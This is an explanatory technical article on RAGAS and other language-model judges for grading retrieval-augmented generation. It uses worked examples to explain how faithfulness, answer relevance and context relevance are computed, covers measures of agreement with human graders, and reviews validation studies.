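# RAGAS and the case against untailored language-model judges in evaluating retrieval-augmented generation

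## What is being graded, and why do it without reference answers?

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers questions by fetching passages from a document collection and having a language model write an answer from them. A language model on its own lacks information about events after its training and is poor at retaining facts that were rare in its training text, and the fetched passages make up for both weaknesses. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) introduced RAGAS, an open-source framework that grades such systems by prompting a general-purpose language model, with no correct answers to compare against. In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) objected that fixed prompts adapt poorly to new document collections. Their system, ARES, instead trains small judging models for each collection. Both systems grade the same three qualities, and a single example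 can show how each goes wrong.

### One question, three ways to fail

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes a RAG system at the telecoms company Orange that answers questions in French from 479 business documents. One test question asks whether a customer who cancels because of the November 2022 price increase has to pay fees. The retriever searches the documents for passages that seem relevant, partly by matching words and partly by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and keeps the best five as the context. The generator, here GPT-3.5, gets the question and the context in one prompt and writes the answer.

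Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, puts the process as a sum over the top k passages:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x)

Here x is the question, y the answer and dᵢ a passage. P(dᵢ | x) is the relevance the retriever assigns to the passage, and P(y | x, dᵢ) is the generator's probability of writing that answer given the passage. Orange's system puts all five passages into one prompt, so it doesn't follow the formula literally, but a bad answer can still come from either factor.

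Suppose the retriever returns five passages about cancelling after a house move, but they don't answer the question. The generator may still write something fluent, but the passages fail on context relevance. RAGAS also penalizes irrelevant text in the context, because long passages cost money to process and models use them less effectively, while ARES gives the passage a yes-or-no label.

Now suppose the retriever finds the right rule, that cancellation is free for some months after the announcement, but the answer adds that the customer's last bill will be refunded. No passage mentions a refund, so the answer fails on faithfulness, the degree to which the context supports its claims. A faithful answer can still be false if it repeats an out-of-date passage. The refund claim could also be true, if the model had learned the policy in training, but it would still be unfaithful because the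 context doesn't support it.

The answer might instead explain, correctly and from the passages, why Orange raised its prices. Every claim would be supported, but the customer still wouldn't know about the fees. This answer would do poorly on answer relevance, which Es and colleagues define without regard to truth. Relevance falls when an answer is incomplete, redundant or about something else.

The three qualities are not independent. Sharma points out that poor context often lowers both qualities of the answer, so one overall grade would not show a developer which part to repair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two rules of thumb for reading separate grades. If the retriever finds the right documents but faithfulness is still low, the passages need better re-ranking. If the answers are faithful but unhelpful, the context probably does not cover enough.

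### The trouble with reference answers

The traditional way to grade a question-answering system is to write the correct answer to each test question beforehand. Orange produced a set of 96 questions this way. Employees read the documents page by page, wrote questions and answers, and marked the words that justified each answer. For 15 questions the documents held no answer, so the right response was some form of "I don't know".

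The cost of reference answers depends on who has to write them. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, hired 34 freelancers to write 903 answers of about 250 words each from retrieved passages. Each answer took a little over ten minutes and cost $2.89 in total. That is affordable, but the topics were general and the writers needed no expertise. Law or medicine would need a specialist, and a reference answer goes out of date whenever someone edits the documents. In the same study, crowd workers graded GPT-4o's answers above the human-written ones on most criteria.

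Then someone has to compare the system's answer with the reference, and the easy way is to count shared words. BLEU counts matching runs of words. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines ROUGE-L as the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. Suppose the reference is "the customer does not pay a fee", which has seven words. The wrong answer "the customer does pay a fee" shares six of them in order and scores 6/7, or 0.86, while the correct answer "cancellation is free of charge" scores zero.

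Gienapp and colleagues tested how well similarity to a reference answer reproduces human rankings. For each topic, they used the answer that people ranked highest as the reference, ranked the other five by their similarity to it, and compared the result with the human ranking. For both BLEU and ROUGE-L, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was at most 0.34 on all seven criteria. The scores can also mislead when the systems being compared share a retriever. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) observes that differences in ROUGE-L then mostly reflect how each system words its final answer.

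Word matching can still be useful, though. At Orange, METEOR, an older overlap score, correlated surprisingly well with human marks. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found in *Judging the Judges* that a crude test of whether the reference string appears anywhere in the response to a trivia question ranked nine language models almost exactly as people did. Word matching seems to work adequately when the right answer is a name or a date, but badly when there are many good ways to write a paragraph.

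### What a language-model judge offers instead

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's output. It can recognise that "free of charge" and "does not pay a fee" mean the same thing, and it is cheap. Gienapp and colleagues paid $44.70 for 10,556 judgments by GPT-4o, against $3,672.54 for 47,320 by people. Evidence on the quality of such judgments is mixed. In that study, GPT-4o agreed with the human judgments barely better than chance. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 result that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, along with later evidence that judges favour their own writing.

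Some judges still use a reference answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the judge checks only whether the system's answer is consistent with the reference, which is a fairly easy task. In reference-free evaluation, the judge has only the question, the context and the system's answer. A developer can then grade the answer to any question a user types, from the first day, without hiring anyone. But the judge has no independent way to check what is true. If the context is wrong and the answer follows it, a faithfulness judge should award full marks. Brabant found that faithfulness and hallucination scores correlated only weakly with people's overall marks for the answers, and thought this unsurprising in metrics with no access to the reference.

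*The RAT* (2026) prints two short reference-free prompts, one for judging whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question and the other for judging whether the answer is relevant. Both allow only "Yes" or "No" as output. Under the second prompt, the answer must also give only correct information from the documents, so this measure of relevance includes something like faithfulness and can differ from what another judge reports as "relevance".

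Prompts like these are zero-shot, meaning that they contain instructions but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds one or more solved examples, called demonstrations, such as a question and a passage with the right verdict. Either kind of prompt can be generic or tailored. A generic prompt uses the same wording and any demonstrations for phone contracts as for surgical notes, while a tailored prompt has wording or demonstrations made for the domain or task. Es and colleagues mention in a footnote that the RAGAS prompts include a demonstration. It does not change with the domain, so the prompts are both few-shot and generic.

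Fine-tuning changes a judge more than any prompt does, because it trains the model's weights on labelled examples of grading. *JudgeBench* (2024) sorts judges into prompted models, fine-tuned models, and groups of models that debate the verdict. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily fit a judge to a domain. *CUS-QA* (2025) compares a general-purpose model with M-Prometheus, which is fine-tuned to judge in many languages, whereas ARES trains its judges on one document collection.

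### How to test a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on the same items, which form a human validation set. The judge cannot replace these human labels by checking itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

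Human graders also agree more on some tasks than on others, and it would be odd to expect a language-model judge to agree with people more than they agree with each other. On trivia, human graders matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), three people who rated how well dialogue summaries stuck to their source agreed only loosely.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists nine commonly used measures of agreement, and the same judge can look very different depending on which is used. Here are five passages, each with a human label and a score between 0 and 1 from a made-up judge.

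| Passage | Human label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | relevant | 0.40 |
| B | relevant | 0.35 |
| C | relevant | 0.15 |
| D | not relevant | 0.20 |
| E | not relevant | 0.05 |

**Item accuracy** is the share of items on which judge and human give the same label. It needs a cut-off to turn the judge's scores into labels. If scores of 0.5 and over count as "relevant", the judge labels every item irrelevant and agrees with the human on two of five (40%). With a cut-off of 0.25, the same scores agree on four of five (80%).

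**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant item scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The table has six such pairs, and the judge ranks five correctly (its one error is scoring C below D), so its AUROC is 0.83, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scoring.

**Root mean squared error** measures how far the scores are from the labels, with "relevant" counted as 1 and "not relevant" as 0. It is the square root of the average squared gap, and here it is 0.56, which is very poor on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean absolute error, which averages the gaps without squaring them, is 0.47. For comparison, *ragR* (2026), which describes an R package for computing RAGAS-type scores, reports mean absolute errors of at most 0.183 against human marks.

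**Pairwise agreement** uses pairs of answers, or pairs of contexts, for the same question. If people prefer one answer in each of ten pairs and the judge scores that answer higher in seven, agreement is 0.7. Random guessing would again average 0.5. Only the order of the scores counts, so giving the preferred answer 0.15 and the other 0.05 is as good as giving them 0.95 and 0.05. Es and colleagues tested RAGAS this way and reported the result as "accuracy", a term other papers may use for item accuracy.

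**Correlation** measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation uses their ranks. Suppose people give three answers 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the judge gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The Pearson correlation is a perfect 1, although every judge score is 0.6 too low. Brabant also warns that a metric that ignored the answer and measured only how hard the question was would correlate with human marks, because easy questions get better answers. Such a metric would give every system the same score, so he recommends testing metrics on at least two systems.

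**Cohen's kappa** corrects agreement for chance. If people pass 90 of 100 answers and a judge passes 90 at random, the two will agree on about 82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so a judge that agrees on 91 has a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label on 85% of items in MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, but its kappa was only 0.51. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both correlation and kappa. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with people, and only 27 of those reached the top tier on kappa.

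**Kendall's tau** compares two rankings, usually of whole systems. It equals the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

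### Right order, wrong scores

A judge can score very well on tau while mislabelling most individual items. Suppose three RAG systems have retrievers that find relevant passages 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the judge labels only one in four relevant passages as relevant but never makes a mistake on an irrelevant one. It will score the systems at 22.5%, 20% and 17.5%, which ranks them correctly even though it has mislabelled 60% of the passages across the three systems.

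In one test, RAGAS ranked systems almost perfectly but misjudged most individual items. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems with known shares of relevant passages, from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one Wikipedia passage, RAGAS ranked the nine by context relevance with a Kendall's tau of 0.94, which means it put one pair out of 36 in the wrong order. Its accuracy on the individual items was 17.2%.

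Thakur and colleagues point out that a language-model judge can score every model too low and still rank them correctly. In their tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed with people much less than GPT-4 Turbo did on single trivia answers, but its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two retrievers, but it doesn't help one who needs to find the bad answers or know whether nine in ten are good.

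This works only if the judge is equally strict with every system. The mock systems probably made that easy, because they mixed good and bad examples from the same source in different proportions. Real systems differ in style, and a judge may prefer some styles to others. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 contests between nine chatbots, each with a human vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of only 0.27 with the voters, but its ranking of the chatbots still had a tau of 0.89 with theirs. GPT-6 Luna, which favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, had a tau of 0.17. Noise must account for some of the low kappas, since each contest had only one user's vote, but it would not explain why one judge's ranking was close to the voters' and the other's was not.

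A judge's average score can also match the human average by luck. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade how closely a student-policy assistant's answers followed the retrieved text, on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge's average was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but the kappa for agreement on individual answers was only 0.40. The judge scored some answers too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancelled.

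A high tau is also easier to get when the systems differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart, and *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* found that automatic rankings got sharply worse when the systems performed similarly. Developers mostly compare one version of a system with the next, so the systems they compare are usually similar.

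## How does RAGAS turn a model's replies into scores?

RAGAS gives an LLM judge small reading tasks, such as listing the statements in an answer or copying out useful sentences, rather than simply asking it to mark the answer out of ten. Ordinary code then turns the judge's replies into a score. Es and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as the judge for every prompt in their experiments. The library lets users pick another model, so two teams can report the same RAGAS metric using quite different judges.

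One small example can illustrate all three metrics. Ragas' *Context Relevancy*, a page of the library's older documentation, uses the question "What is the capital of France?" and a two-sentence context. The first sentence describes the country's old cities, mountain villages and beaches. The second names Paris as the capital and mentions the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a system answers: "The capital of France is Paris. It is home to the Louvre and has about two million inhabitants."

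### Faithfulness

Faithfulness takes two prompts. The first contains the question and the answer, and tells the judge to "create one or more statements from each sentence in the given answer". The aim is to get short assertions that the judge can check separately, since a long sentence may mix supported and unsupported claims. From the Paris answer, the judge might produce these:

1. Paris is the capital of France.
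2. The Louvre is in Paris.
3. Paris has about two million inhabitants.

The second prompt contains the context and all the statements together. For each statement, the judge writes a brief explanation and then "Yes" if the context supports it or "No" if it doesn't. At the end it repeats the verdicts in order and in a fixed format, which code can read. The score is

F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number with a "Yes". The context supports the first two statements about Paris but has nothing on its population, so F is 2/3, or 0.67.

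The score depends on how the judge splits the answer into statements. In the worked example on Ragas' current documentation page, *Faithfulness*, the context describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The page splits this into a statement about the place, which the context supports, and one about the date, which it doesn't, so the answer scores 0.5. The prompt also permits the judge to keep the sentence whole, in which case the same answer would score 0, or to separate the day from the year, in which case it would score 2/3.

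All statements also count equally, so a long answer can get a high faithfulness score despite containing a serious invented claim. Suppose the customer from Orange wants to cancel after a price increase, and the reply gives the right rule but adds an invented refund. That reply scores 1/2. If it also included eight more facts from the passages, it would score 9/10, although the customer would still expect a refund.

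If an answer makes no claims, |S| is zero and the formula is undefined. This matters for replies such as "I don't know", which are sometimes right.

### Answer relevance

For answer relevance, RAGAS works backwards. The judge sees the answer but neither the question nor the context, and gets the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer." It does this n times. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then processes the real question q and each generated question qᵢ. Es and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The score is the average similarity between the real question and the generated ones:

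AR = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

The paper does not specify a value for n. Version 0.2.2 of the library uses three by default, and its reference page, Ragas' *Metrics*, recommends three to five.

The reasoning is that a judge can infer the question from a good answer. Ragas' *Answer relevance* gives the example of a question asking where France is and what its capital is, with the poor answer that France is in western Europe. From that answer, a judge would probably generate "Where is France?", which is only half of the real question, so the similarity falls. Unneeded detail should also lower the score, because it tends to appear in the generated questions.

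For the Paris answer, the judge might write the following questions. The similarities are made up but plausible.

| Generated question | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 1.00 |
| Which city is the capital of France and home to the Louvre? | 0.92 |
| What is the capital of France, and how many people live there? | 0.90 |

The average is 0.94. The answer loses a little for the Louvre and the population, which nobody asked about.

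Some of the loss can come from the judge's own wording. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a set of notes from a genetics database project, lists three questions that a model generated from the answer that air pollution is the most cited environmental factor for the onset of asthma. One of them asks for the "leading cause" of asthma in relation to the environment, which is different from the most cited factor, and the model introduced that change.

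By design, a false answer can score as well as a true one, because the judge never sees the context. Es and colleagues include an example answer that names James Cameron as the director of *Oppenheimer* and Tom Cruise as its star. The judge should write much the same question from this answer as from the correct one, so the two should get similar scores.

The metric also favours answers that repeat the question, which is less welcome. "Paris" is a good reply to the question about France's capital, but a judge given only that word could write a question about the Eiffel Tower or the 2024 Olympics. "The capital of France is a well-known city" doesn't answer the question, but it would lead the judge to write one close to it.

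Later versions of the prompt deal with some evasive answers. In the version that GeneNetwork reproduces, the judge also marks whether the answer is noncommittal, such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". In the separate implementation that AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* documents, the score is 0 if every generation carries that mark. This keeps a system from scoring well by evading questions, but it also gives 0 to an honest "I don't know" when the retrieved documents hold no answer. A developer who averaged the scores over all of Orange's test questions would penalize the system for 15 responses that it ought to give.

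### Why a similarity of 0.9 is not a grade

The similarity in the formula is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. Identical directions give 1, perpendicular ones give 0, and opposite ones give −1. It is tempting to read 0 as "irrelevant" and 0.5 as "half relevant", but embedding models are not built to put unrelated texts at right angles.

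An imaginary embedding model, A, gives every text a vector of length 1. A second imaginary model, B, uses the same vectors with the number 2 added to the end of each. The extra number is the same for all texts, so it holds no information about them. But it adds 4 to every product a · b and makes every vector √5 long, so a similarity of s under model A becomes (s + 4)/5 under model B.

| Generated question | Similarity under A | Similarity under B |
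|---|---|---|
| Same as the real question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Close to it | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| On the same broad subject | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Both models put the questions in the same order, and their scores carry the same information. But a pass mark of 0.85 would reject a close question under A and accept one that is merely on the same subject under B. Differences also shrink, so an improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 under A becomes one from 0.90 to 0.96 under B. Many real embedding models are more like B, because they still give unrelated English sentences clearly positive similarities. Real models also differ by more than a constant, so switching models can change the order of the answers as well as their scores.

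In an example from the documentation, the system answers "When was the first super bowl?" by saying that it was held on 15 January 1967. The answer is direct and complete, but the metric gives it 0.9165, possibly because the generated question used slightly different words from the real one. Whether 0.9165 is high depends on what a useless answer would score with the same embedding model, which a developer can find out by scoring some answers against the wrong questions.

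Scores from different projects are harder to compare because users can choose the embedding model as well as the judge. The reference page for version 0.2.2 gives BAAI's bge-base-en as an example, and Ragas' guide *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* has examples with models from OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face. If one system scores 0.88 for answer relevance with one of these models and another system scores 0.91 with a different model, the difference is not evidence that the second system gives more relevant answers.

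### Context relevance, and what happens when the context grows

Context relevance takes a single prompt. The judge gets the question and the context, and has to extract sentences that "can potentially help answer the following question", without changing them. If it finds none, or believes that the context cannot answer the question, it must return the phrase "Insufficient Information", which amounts to extracting nothing. The score is

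CR = number of extracted sentences / total number of sentences in the context

In the Paris example, the judge should extract the second sentence and leave the first, so CR is 1/2, or 0.5.

The older documentation then adds two sentences to the context, one about France's wines and cuisine and one about its historic sites, including the Lascaux cave drawings and the palace of Versailles. The sentence about Paris is unchanged, and nothing in the new text contradicts it. The judge should again extract one sentence, but the context now has four, so CR falls to 1/4. If the system gives the same answer as before, its other scores don't change. Answer relevance doesn't use the context, and faithfulness stays at 0.67 because the new sentences don't mention the population of Paris.

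| | Two-sentence context | Four-sentence context |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Answer relevance | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Context relevance | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Es and colleagues intended the metric to penalize irrelevant text, so its score can mislead someone who reads it as a measure of whether the retriever found the right passage. The retriever found the right passage both times, so a yes-or-no label like the one in ARES should be "yes" for both contexts. But a pass mark of 0.5 on the RAGAS score would accept the first context and reject the second.

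The retriever's settings limit CR. Suppose the retriever always returns k passages of s sentences each, and the question needs m sentences. Even if the retriever finds all of them, CR cannot be higher than m/(k · s). With five passages of eight sentences and one needed sentence, the maximum is 1/40, or 0.025. Doubling k to ten makes the retriever more likely to include the needed sentence but halves the maximum. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between retrievers that return about the same amount of text, because the difference then comes from how many useful sentences each one found.

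How the text is divided into sentences affects the score too. The documentation's sentence about Paris also covers fashion houses, museums and monuments. If an editor split it into three sentences, with the capital in only one of them, the context would grow from two sentences to four and its score would drop to 0.25, even though the information was the same.

Extra text can also repeat the information needed to answer a question, which makes the right score unclear. One example from Es and colleagues asks when the Chimnabai Clock Tower in Vadodara, India, was completed and whom it was named after. The short context has two sentences, and the second answers both parts, so CR is 1/2. The padded context has eight sentences, not counting a one-word heading. It includes the original answer and later repeats the date and the name in two separate sentences. A judge would extract three sentences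 if it took every helpful one, for a score of 3/8 (0.375), but only one if it stopped when it had enough, for a score of 1/8 (0.125). The paper calls the extracted sentences "crucial", which supports the lower score, but the prompt includes anything that could potentially help, which supports the higher one.

A similar conflict arises when the context answers only part of a question. Suppose the question is where France is and what its capital is, and the context gives only the location. The judge could extract the sentence about the location, because it helps answer the question. But the judge could also return "Insufficient Information", because the context can't fully answer the question. The score would then be 0, the same as for a context unrelated to the question.

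Besides these ambiguities, ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in longer contexts, as Es and colleagues observed. So when context relevance falls after a developer retrieves more text, part of the fall comes from dividing by a larger number of sentences and part may come from the judge's errors, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

### The demonstrations in the prompts

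The paper doesn't print the demonstrations, but the Ragas code repository has three for the prompt that splits an answer into statements. They cover who Albert Einstein was and what he is best known for, a liquid in which cadmium chloride dissolves slightly, and whether Shahul and Jithin (the first names of the framework's first two authors) were of the same nationality. The paper's footnote refers to a single demonstration, so the published results may have used a different set.

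Two of these examples show the judge how to complete a short answer with information from the question. In one, the answer to a question about cadmium chloride is just "alcohol", which becomes the statement "Cadmium Chloride is slightly soluble in alcohol." In the other, "they" becomes "Shahul and Jithin". The judge has to do this for documents on any subject, because a word like "alcohol" alone makes no claim that a context can support or contradict.

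The Einstein example is less helpful. The answer describes him as German-born, a theoretical physicist and one of the greatest physicists ever, and credits him with the theory of relativity and contributions to quantum mechanics. The model output in the demonstration lists only two statements, that he was born in Germany and that he was best known for relativity. This complies with the instruction, which requires at least one statement per sentence, but any claim left off the list never reaches the second prompt. If a judge likewise omitted the unsupported population claim from the Paris answer, faithfulness would rise from 2/3 to 2/2. A strong judge may well list every claim despite the example.

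In the Ragas proposal *modify first prompt of faithfullness*, a contributor suggested adding a fourth demonstration, in which the question asks where the Tokyo Tower is and the answer is "Nintendo". The correct output would be "None", since no sensible statement follows from that answer. GitHub lists the proposal as closed.

The paper's first author published a version of the second faithfulness prompt with a demonstration on 17 December 2023, under the GitHub account shahules786 (2023). The demonstration pairs four statements with a context that briefly describes John, a computer science student who takes courses in data structures, algorithms and database management, and often stays late in the library.

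| Statement | Verdict | Reason in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| John is majoring in Biology. | No | His subject is computer science |
| John is taking a course on Artificial Intelligence. | No | The list of his courses doesn't include it |
| John is a dedicated student. | Yes | His long hours imply dedication |
| John has a part-time job. | No | The context doesn't mention a job |

In the examples, a statement fails if the context contradicts it or doesn't address it. A statement can pass without appearing in the context if it follows from what is there. But only the third statement shows how large an inference the judge may make, and inferring dedication from late nights in the library needs no expert knowledge.

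The prompt for context recall, a metric the developers added later, includes an example question about who won the 2020 ICC World Cup in cricket. The example appears in *Ragas evaluation in depth insights*, a guide to the library by the software company Pixion. The examples in these prompts cover famous physicists, basic chemistry, nationality, student life and sport. None resembles a phone contract or a surgical note, although version 0.4 lets users substitute their own examples.

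### How the library has changed

The metrics were already changing in the library's first months. In an early commit, Ragas' *Rename metrics*, the developers renamed "factuality" to "faithfulness" to keep the two ideas apart. At that stage, the library measured answer relevance with a small custom model that estimated how likely the question was given the answer, rather than with cosine similarity. It also combined its scores into one "ragas_score" by taking their harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of them is low. For example, scores of 1 and 0 have a harmonic mean of 0 but an ordinary average of 0.5. The list of metrics for version 0.4 has no such combined score.

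Es and colleagues released version 0.0.1 of RAGAS on 14 May 2023 and version 0.1.0 on 7 February 2024. Version 0.2.0 followed on 14 October 2024, and with it Ragas announced that the library would also evaluate conversations and agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Version 0.3.0 came out on 17 July 2025 and version 0.4.0 on 3 December 2025. Ragas (2026) released version 0.4.3 on 13 January 2026, the latest release listed on the project's Python package index page, *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*.

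Two of the original metrics have kept their basic design. Faithfulness is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, and answer relevance compares generated questions with the user's question. Neither requires a reference answer. The larger changes are in how the library grades retrieval.

| Metric in version 0.4 | What it measures | Does it need a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
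| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the context supports | No |
| Answer relevance | Similarity of generated questions to the real one | No |
| Context recall | Whether the retriever found all the relevant material | Yes |
| Context precision | Whether relevant passages rank above irrelevant ones | Yes, except in one variant |
| Context relevance | Percentage of the context that is relevant | No |

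For context recall, the judge checks whether the context supports each sentence of the reference answer. The score is the share of sentences that are supported. If the reference is "Paris is the capital of France", both the short and the long context in the example score 1/1, so harmless extra sentences in the context don't lower the score. But someone has to write the reference answer, which is work that RAGAS originally avoided.

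Context precision measures how well the retriever places useful passages near the top of the list, so irrelevant passages at the bottom lower this score less than they lower context relevance. The main version uses a reference answer to decide which passages are useful. The variant without a reference, which the library formerly called context utilization, uses the system's own answer. This saves the work of preparing reference answers but makes the score less independent of the system, because a passage that led the system to a wrong answer could count as useful.

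Ragas has changed its treatment of context relevance, the metric at the centre of the dispute with ARES, several times. The sample output in the early commit includes a context relevance of 0.817. A later README, Ragas' *Evaluation framework for your Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) pipelines*, labels the same 0.817 "context_precision" and adds reference answers to the sample data. The number was evidently an illustration, but the new label shows which metric the developers were putting forward. By version 0.2.2, of 22 October 2024, the old context relevance metric was missing from the reference page. Version 0.4 again has a metric called ContextRelevance, which the migration guide describes as the percentage of retrieved context that is relevant. It may not use the same prompt or formula as the old metric, so a 2023 result for "RAGAS context relevance" shouldn't be applied to the current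 library without checking the code.

Ragas can also use a small classifier instead of a prompted judge for the second step of faithfulness, where each statement gets its "Yes" or "No". The company Vectara trained this classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, to detect hallucinations in text from language models. A prompted judge still has to split the answer into statements first, so the classifier never checks any claim that the judge drops. The documentation for version 0.1.21, of 3 October 2024, already included this option. The current documentation describes it only under the old programming interface, which the developers plan to remove in version 1.0.

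HHEM replaces a prompt with training, but it remains a general-purpose tool: a telecoms company and a hospital would use the same weights.

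## How well do RAGAS scores agree with people?

Es and colleagues built a dataset called WikiEval to test RAGAS because they knew of no public dataset in which people had judged all three qualities. They picked 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent to be in the judge's training data. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction, then answered it with that introduction as context. This gave each question a good answer and a good context, and the researchers then made worse versions for comparison.

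| Quality | Original | How the researchers made a worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Answer written from the Wikipedia text | ChatGPT answered without the text |
| Answer relevance | The same answer | ChatGPT had instructions to answer "in an incomplete manner" |
| Context relevance | The page's introduction | They added sentences from pages that link to it |

A few pages had no links pointing to them, so ChatGPT extended the context for those instead. Two annotators then chose the better version in each pair. They agreed on about 95% of pairs for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevance, and they settled the rest by discussion. RAGAS counted as right on a pair if it scored the annotators' choice higher.

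The researchers also tried two simpler ways of using ChatGPT as a judge. One prompt defined the quality and asked for a score from 0 to 10. The other gave the same definition and asked which of the two versions was better.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 (0.85–0.98) | 0.78 (0.65–0.87) | 0.70 (0.56–0.81) |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) | 0.63 (0.49–0.75) |
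| Choice between the two | 0.54 (0.40–0.67) | 0.40 (0.28–0.54) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) |

The paper reports only the main figures. The bracketed ranges are 95% confidence intervals for 50 pairs, calculated with Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when a proportion is close to 1.

### What 50 pairs can show

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true agreement of 0.70 and 50 pairs, that is 0.065, so another 50 pages could easily have given 0.63 or 0.77. The exact counts are also a little unclear, since 0.95 of 50 is 47.5 and 0.63 of 50 is 31.5. Half-points for ties or averaging over several runs would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention either for RAGAS.

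RAGAS and the direct score were tested on the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair is more informative than comparing their intervals. For context relevance, the gap between 0.70 and 0.63 is only three or four pairs. Even if RAGAS was right on every pair that the direct score got right, and on four more, this would be weak evidence that RAGAS is better. If two equally accurate methods differed on four pairs, the same method would be right on all four one time in eight. For faithfulness, the gap is 11 or 12 pairs, which is unlikely to be due to chance however the two methods' errors overlap. The gap for answer relevance is also unlikely to be due to chance, though only just.

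The two baselines were weak, however. Whenever the direct score gave both versions the same mark, the researchers broke the tie at random. A judge that tied on half the pairs and ordered 94% of the others correctly would score 0.72, the direct score's figure for faithfulness. So the direct score may have rarely put a pair in the wrong order but been too coarse to separate many of them. RAGAS produces fractions and averages, which tie less often. The other baseline chose between two answers in one prompt, and Es and colleagues note that the order of the answers can influence the result. None of the three figures for that method is clearly different from guessing.

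### Why deliberate contrasts are easy

The two answers in each faithfulness pair are very different, because ChatGPT wrote one of them without the Wikipedia text and, knowing nothing about the events, had to guess or decline. Developers typically face an answer that is right except for one clause, such as the invented refund in the Orange example. A judge could get all 50 WikiEval pairs right and still consistently miss errors of that kind.

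RAGAS agreed with people less on answer relevance. Es and colleagues attribute this mostly to the deliberately incomplete answers, which often differed only subtly from the originals. But the setting also helped RAGAS, because the metric has a model guess the question from the answer, and here a ChatGPT model had written the real question too. Customers' questions are less tidy, and a model is less likely to reproduce their wording.

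The context pairs have another weakness, which is that the worse context always contained the better one plus extra text. If the annotators nearly always preferred the original, as the design intended, then a program that simply picked the context with fewer sentences would have agreed with them nearly every time. RAGAS also favors shorter contexts, because it divides the number of sentences the judge extracts by the total number in the context, yet its agreement with the annotators was only 0.70. The judge must often have extracted enough extra sentences from the padded version, or few enough from the original, to cancel that advantage.

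And since the test used only the order within each pair, it couldn't show where a pass mark should go.

### Telecom standards

Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues at the telecoms company Ericsson tested RAGAS on specialised material in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024). They used 715 questions that subject experts had written about standards from 3GPP, the body that specifies mobile networks. They had found RAGAS scores hard to interpret because the scores conflicted with those of their experts, so they changed the library's code to save every intermediate reply from the judge.

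They also tested metrics that need a reference answer. For factual correctness, the judge sorts statements into those found in both the answer and the reference (TP), only in the answer (FP), or only in the reference (FN). The score is

FC = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

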